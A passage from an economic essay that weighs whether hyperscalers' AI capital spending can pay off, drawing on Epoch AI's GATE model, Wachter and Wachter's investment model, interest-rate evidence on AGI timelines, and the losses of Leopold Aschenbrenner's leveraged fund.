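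Epoch AI also cited the stock market, where chipmakers' valuations implied that investors expected AI to generate over a trillion dollars a year. This is weak support, because those investors' expectations are what is in dispute.

Epoch AI's estimates of AI's value to the economy are more useful. About 34% of American work tasks can be done remotely, and it calculated what would happen if AI helped with some of them.

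| What AI does | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| Raises output by 10% in half of remote tasks | about 1% |
| Doubles output in 10% of remote tasks | 1–2% |
| Doubles output in half of remote tasks | 6–10% |

The gains are small relative to the work affected because tasks depend on each other. A software company that doubles its programming output won't double its sales if it has the same sales team.

The $2 trillion of value that the hyperscalers' equipment would have to generate is about 1.6% of world GDP. If the American estimates roughly hold elsewhere, AI could create that much by doubling output in a tenth of remote tasks, which is far short of AGI. But the value may come too slowly. Epoch AI's calculation has no timetable, and in its historical comparison, online sales took about a decade to match what companies had invested in information technology in 1999. At 25% annual depreciation, a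 chip would lose about 94% of its value in that time.

*AI in 2030* does not forecast when AGI will arrive, because Epoch AI considered it too uncertain how much more computing AGI would need and whether it would also need new algorithms.

It estimated that the largest training run would use around 10 GW, up from 6 GW in the previous year's estimate. One reason to doubt the earlier figure is that it assumed longer runs would cut the power needed to a third, but runs seemed to have settled at around two months. A developer that trains for much longer risks losing out to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Without that saving, the 2024 calculation gives 17 GW, which is still only a sixth of Aschenbrenner's figure.

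### Longer waits and slower chip growth

In a later essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued that building in stages would itself slow the buildout. The lead time is the gap between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use, and it grows with the size of the investment.

| What a lab has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
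| Buy chips | $30 million–1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. These delays accumulate if investors wait to see what one stage earns before they fund the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

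Companies can avoid some of the delay by ordering early, as Anthropic has done, but then they give up the protection staged investment was supposed to provide.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has also slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth is uneven across suppliers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's quarterly shipments of Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

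Slower growth in supply makes the 2030 training run harder to achieve. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI expected to grow 2.3-fold a year. If training runs grow fourfold a year, the largest will need about 40% of all capacity by 2030. In 2024 Epoch AI's central estimate was that one company could devote 26% of capacity to a single run. Longer runs or lower-precision arithmetic could make up the difference. Otherwise the trend will slow before 2030, even if the money is available.

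### How GATE works

Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Both increase "effective compute", which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Developers use part of it to train AI that can do a wider range of tasks and the rest to run "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Those workers raise economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

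Epoch AI's default assumption is that AI can do every task once a training run reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP. That is about 16 million times the size of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, although better algorithms would make up part of the difference. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the threshold as highly uncertain and gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41.

Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy. GATE combines the work done on all tasks into a single labour input:

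labour input = (average of [work done on each task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The default value of ρ is −0.65, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and all the people who did them move to the other 70%. Labour input then rises only about 2.5-fold. If AI can do 90% of tasks, it rises about 345-fold. Economists call the limit that the remaining tasks place on these gains a Baumol effect.

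GATE has no companies. An imaginary social planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and ordinary investment so as to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which people discount the future and g is population growth. The higher η is, the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The planner gives up consumption today whenever doing so yields enough extra consumption later.

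### The $25 trillion result

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the planner should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five hyperscalers' total capex that year was $381 billion, about 1/65 of that. The optimum is so high because people can enjoy an enormous increase in consumption once AI can do all work, and because the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. More investment brings that increase sooner.

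Potlogea and Ho tested two changes that should reduce investment. The first was an "R&D wedge" of 10, which lowers the effective return on research because rivals and the wider economy get much of the benefit. It hardly changed initial investment. The second added uncertainty, giving the planner a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do them all. With both changes, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 40 times what the hyperscalers spent.

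This is less reassuring for investors than it looks. The wedge applies only to research into chips and algorithms. The planner still counts the full value of the work the chips do, while a company counts only what customers pay for it. The uncertainty test is also fairly generous, since it assumes a 50% chance of complete automation, much higher than many economists would give.

Epoch AI doesn't treat the $25 trillion as a forecast. In the launch post, *GATE* (2025), it gives a slightly lower figure, nearly $20 trillion a year, calls it unrealistic, and advises readers to treat the results as qualitative. One reason is that the model lets software replace human labour in every task, although many tasks would require robots. Potlogea and Ho also consider the model's default 2027 growth rate of 23% extremely unlikely. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI calls the investment result dubious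 and considers spending on that scale highly unlikely, partly because the costs are enormous and the returns deeply uncertain.

Potlogea and Ho still think the result should move people somewhat towards the view that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest several reasons why investors spend so much less than the planner, including possible regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and conformism, but say they can't identify the main one. They also accept that investors may see flaws in GATE that its builders missed. The gap is so large that this explanation deserves at least as much weight as the others, and GATE is poor evidence about whether $800 billion a year is too much or too little.

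### What the reviewers objected to

Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, praised the model but thought its predictions might be fragile. GATE uses a single fixed value of ρ, but people and AI will probably work together in different ways as AI improves. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise that professional or take over the job. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and the harm AI might do, such as helping people make biological weapons. Developers don't pay for such harm, so they might be investing more than is good for society.

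The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought GATE was too conservative. He called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they in effect left out AI that is faster or better than any human, and such AI might speed up research or find new ways to make chips. Even GATE's aggressive 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation. He had spent only about three hours on the paper and skipped parts of it.

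Objections from both sides show that the model's results depend heavily on assumptions nobody can yet test, not that the model is about right.

### A planner's optimum and a company's profit

Suppose companies spent $25 trillion on AI equipment and AI then created $30 trillion of value a year, which is 60% of Potlogea and Ho's $50 trillion estimate of the world's labour pay. At a 40% user cost, the equipment would cost $10 trillion a year, so the planner would see a net gain of $20 trillion a year. Sellers would break even if they kept a third of the value. If they kept a fifth, they would collect $6 trillion and lose $4 trillion a year, despite the planner's gain.

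Golub notes that the planner and the market would choose the same investment only if markets were sufficiently complete and there were some way to pay researchers for benefits that spread to others. AI doesn't meet those conditions. The cost of training is especially hard to recover, because a lab pays it once and competition between similar models then pushes prices down towards the cost of running them. The public benefits from the training even if the lab doesn't get its money back.

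Financing is a further obstacle. GATE's planner can set aside a quarter of the world's output, while companies have to persuade people to lend or invest it. Borrowing on that scale would push up interest rates and therefore the return AI has to earn, but GATE has no interest rates, wages or prices.

Companies may also have reason to invest more than a planner would. If a lab spends $10 billion on a slightly better model and wins $15 billion of business from a rival, it makes a profit, though customers may gain little. Golub points out that firms in a winner-take-all market may overinvest early to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. A company that expects to win such a market could rationally spend heavily even if the industry loses money overall.

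## How beliefs about timing change the size of the bet

A company that buys AI chips is betting on when AGI will arrive as well as on the technology itself. At 25% annual depreciation, equipment keeps 56% of its value after two years, 24% after five and 6% after ten. If AGI makes computing far more profitable, the owner benefits only from what is left of the equipment when that happens.

### What a delay costs

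Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips. Before AGI, each dollar of the chips' remaining value earns 30 cents a year, less than the 40-cent user cost. After AGI, it earns 60 cents. The table gives the gain or loss in today's money, after allowing for a 15% required return.

| AGI arrives after | Value left | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | +$24 billion |
| 2 years | 56% | +$7 billion |
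| 3 years | 42% | −$4 billion |
| 5 years | 24% | −$16 billion |
| 10 years | 6% | −$24 billion |

The company breaks even if AGI arrives in about two and a half years. If each remaining dollar of equipment earned twice as much after AGI, or $1.20 a year, the company would break even with AGI about five years away. With AGI ten years away, each remaining dollar would have to earn about $7.50 a year to justify the same purchase.

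A company that thinks AGI will take either two years or ten needs to be about 78% sure of the earlier date to justify the investment, because it would lose more if AGI came late than it would gain if AGI came early. It would lose even more if it kept replacing worn-out chips while it waited. Maintaining $100 billion of equipment that earns 30 cents on the dollar leaves the owners $10 billion a year short of their required return, or $100 billion over a decade.

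The best argument for buying early is that anyone who already owned chips could charge far more than 60 cents once AGI looked close. Companies that had bought only what today's customers will pay for would all be ordering more at once, and large data centres take two or three years to build. The argument works only if AGI arrives before the chips wear out.

### How much to build when a boom is uncertain

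Wachter and Wachter work out how much equipment a profit-maximising company should want when it is unsure whether AI is about to improve sharply. In their model, a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Companies have to install equipment the year before, without knowing whether the boom will come. With capital's share of output at one-third, the rule is:

desired capital = capital wanted with no chance of a boom × [(1 − p) + p × 2.7^(2/3)]^(3/2)

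Here p is the probability of a boom next year. The term 2.7^(2/3) is about 1.93, so equipment already in place earns 93% more if the boom comes. The outer exponent reflects diminishing returns, because each extra chip earns a little less than the one before. Companies stop buying when the next chip would not cover its user cost.

| Chance of a boom next year | Desired capital | Increase |
|---|---|---|
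| 0 | $1.67 trillion | |
| 10% | $1.91 trillion | 14% |
| 25% | $2.29 trillion | 37% |
| 50% | $2.97 trillion | 78% |
| 100% | $4.49 trillion | 169% |

At 50%, the companies are taking a real gamble. Their last dollar of equipment earns 53 cents a year if the boom comes and 27 cents if it doesn't, which barely covers depreciation.

Only the probability of a boom next year matters in this version of the model. A company that expects a boom in five years has no reason to build for it now, because it can order equipment later and still have it in time. Real companies have to look two or three years ahead, but a boom in the late 2030s still shouldn't affect what they buy in 2026.

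Spending would also be very unstable. In Wachter and Wachter's example, the chance of a boom rises to 50% in 2028, and companies spend $1.7 trillion that year. They spend $5.8 trillion in 2029 if the boom arrives and $741 billion if it doesn't. Construction delays would smooth this out, and Wachter and Wachter also model companies that close only a third of the gap to their target each year. Even so, chip suppliers could lose a large part of their sales after one disappointing year.

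### The growth implied by the spending

The same model can also be used to infer beliefs from spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers had $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, and that $2.45 trillion of capex between 2024 and 2027 makes sense only if productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. They treat the spending as a response to a boom that managers think has already happened. On this reading, the companies are buying equipment for AI roughly as it is now, and any gains from AGI would be extra.

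To see what might come next, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the 5% figure comes from the spending. The larger figures depend on the 50% probabilities that Wachter and Wachter assumed for future AI, which they chose because 50% represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Still, 5% is several times what Acemoglu's estimate would imply.

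Under the same rule, companies would also want $1.67 trillion of equipment if there had been no boom yet but they saw a 26% chance each year of a tenfold one. So investors can't tell from capex figures alone whether managers are responding to AI they already have or betting on AGI.

### Fear of rivals

Wachter and Wachter's inference assumes that the companies, taken together, aren't destroying value. Competition could make that assumption false. If five companies each had a fifth of the market and all expected to end up with half, each would build 2.5 times as much equipment as before. An economist using the model would then infer a 2.5-fold productivity boom, even though productivity hadn't improved.

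Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem, citing Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 work on winner-take-all research races. They also repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The results still imply a boom, ranging from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. But a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also invest heavily, and the calculation can't separate that motive from an expectation of better technology.

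Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

Spending on AI out of fear of rivals can be rational even without AGI. If a company makes $100 billion a year from an existing business, and holding back on AI would raise its chance of losing that business by 20 percentage points, it can justify spending $20 billion a year to avoid that risk. At a 40% user cost, that pays for $50 billion of equipment, even if the equipment brings in no new revenue. This fear still partly depends on beliefs about AI, because a company would not worry about falling behind if it thought AI would be useless.

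Some companies may spend less than their managers' beliefs would suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the industry to be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of annual revenue and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Growth that came a year late could also bankrupt it.

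Suppose Anthropic, at its current size, expected its revenue to triple in a year and ordered computing that costs $170 billion a year. If the growth came a year late, it would owe $170 billion while taking in $81 billion. Alphabet could cover a gap like that for a while with advertising revenue, but a lab would need new investors just after its forecast had failed. Capital spending can therefore overstate how strongly hyperscalers believe in AGI and understate how strongly labs do.

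### What interest rates suggest

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, because real interest rates (rates after inflation) were too low. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them don't have much reason to save either. Both beliefs should push rates up. For the case of faster growth, the standard formula is:

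real interest rate ≈ impatience + η × expected growth

η means the same here as in GATE. With impatience of 1% and η equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If investors expected ten years of 2% growth followed by twenty of 10%, a 30-year bond should yield about 8% after inflation.

According to Wachter and Wachter, the actual yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.7% in May 2026, far below 8%. The yield was roughly 1.5% when Chow and his colleagues wrote, but heavy government borrowing could explain the rise.

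Several replies weaken the argument without disposing of it:

- Growth may not reach the people who buy bonds. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would save more, which pushes rates down.
- Investors may simply be wrong. Anyone who disagrees can bet on higher rates, but might lose money for years before being proved right, so few people are in a position to correct the price.
- Uncertainty makes people save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with booms arriving at 4% a year and a fairly typical level of risk aversion, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even once AI makes up nearly the whole economy.

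The last reply depends on booms being rare. If AI is 8% of the economy and the chance of a boom rises to 50%, the one-year safe rate rises by about 2.5 percentage points under the same formula. Two years of that increase would add less than 0.2 points to a 30-year yield, so long-term bonds are a poor test of whether investors expect one sudden jump. Most investors apparently don't expect decades of explosive growth, which long-term bonds test better.

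Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how bond yields moved when labs released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields generally fell, the opposite of what Chow and his colleagues would predict if the releases made investors expect faster growth. But investors might have become less worried about catastrophe, which would also lower yields.

Share prices suggest more optimism. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders require a real return of about 8%, which implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year over the long run. They derive their 4% annual chance of a boom from that growth rate. This estimate is probably too high, because share buybacks also raise dividends per share without any growth in the business.

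Expecting a boom can even discourage investment. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if AI were nearly the whole economy, the extra risk would add about three percentage points to the return shareholders demand over the safe rate. Together with the higher safe rate, that would raise the user cost of AI equipment from 40% to almost 44% and cut desired capital by about 12%, canceling nearly all of the increase from a 10% chance of a boom.

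### 2028 or 2040

In a letter to his fund's investors on 24 November, Aschenbrenner still predicted superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He expects AI to speed up its own development, with 2027 alone bringing about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Chinese-language account of the letter.

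His evidence comes largely from the labs. At OpenAI, AI agents now put in about eight working days for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The research organisation METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. This is better evidence for short timelines than anything Aschenbrenner had in 2024. However, AI helps most with well-defined tasks, and the hours agents work don't measure how much they achieve.

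He also forecasts that the leading labs' combined revenue will pass $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Even if labs other than OpenAI and Anthropic contribute some of that revenue, sales would have to grow roughly sevenfold in 13 months, compared with the industry's recent growth of threefold a year. Investors will soon know whether he is right, and if he is, the equipment will easily pay for itself.

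Ege Erdil, a lead author of GATE, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, much later than GATE's default settings would suggest. Equipment that companies buy at the end of 2026 will have 56% of its value left at the end of 2028, but only about 2% at the end of 2040. Someone with Erdil's median should therefore expect today's chips to wear out before full automation, although that median leaves some chance of a much earlier date, and full automation is a higher bar than AGI.

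That person could still support the spending, because AI might create enough value long before it automated everything. But revenue from ordinary AI products would have to cover the cost of the chips within a few years, without counting the wages that AGI might one day replace.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner started a fund in 2024 to invest other people's money based on his views. It began with about $225 million and bought shares in companies that supply data centres, including the memory maker SK Hynix and the cloud company CoreWeave. It also sold software companies short, betting that their shares would fall. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, gives returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025 and 439% for the first half of 2026. Together, those would multiply an investor's money almost nineteenfold.

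AI shares then fell in July 2026. On 24 July Aschenbrenner told investors that the drop was a buying opportunity, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within a week he had sold about $16 billion of shares to the hedge fund Citadel, in a deal that took less than 24 hours (李, *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*). Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion that month.

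Other accounts put the peak lower. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the figure at more than $20 billion. Aschenbrenner gives a 67% loss for July, so if $10 billion was left, the starting value would have been about $30 billion. The $45 billion may include shares he bought with borrowed money.

Borrowing turned a bad month into a near-collapse. Son reports leverage of up to 400%, or $4 of investments for every $1 of the fund's own money. At that level, a 17% fall in the investments loses about 67% of the fund, and a 25% fall wipes it out. Before that point, lenders issue margin calls, which are demands for more cash, and a fund that can't pay has to sell at whatever price it can get. The short positions added to the losses, because software shares rose while chip shares fell, as 龙 reports.

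In *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, Stanciuc (2026) blames risk management rather than the thesis. That is mostly right. A month of falling share prices is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing afterwards. Without borrowing, the fund would have lost about 17% on the same holdings and could have waited for prices to recover. With that much debt, Aschenbrenner had to be right about share prices every month, and he couldn't have predicted July's prices even from a correct AGI forecast.

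The fund's gains are equally weak evidence that the data centres will pay off. A memory maker gets paid when Amazon buys its chips, whether or not Amazon earns the money back. Aschenbrenner made his investors rich by correctly predicting that companies would spend enormous sums on AI, but his success doesn't show that the spending was wise.

Aschenbrenner was buying again within days, starting with a $400 million investment. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. SharonAI fell 58% in October and another 11% in November, though the filings don't show whether the fund still owned it. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was up 88.5% for the year to September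 despite its third-quarter loss of 65%, and that about 70% of its portfolio was in public shares after Anthropic's initial public offering.

Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing and short selling for now, though he has talked to banks about borrowing again. He is also looking for a chief risk officer. According to Dina, he wrote to investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."
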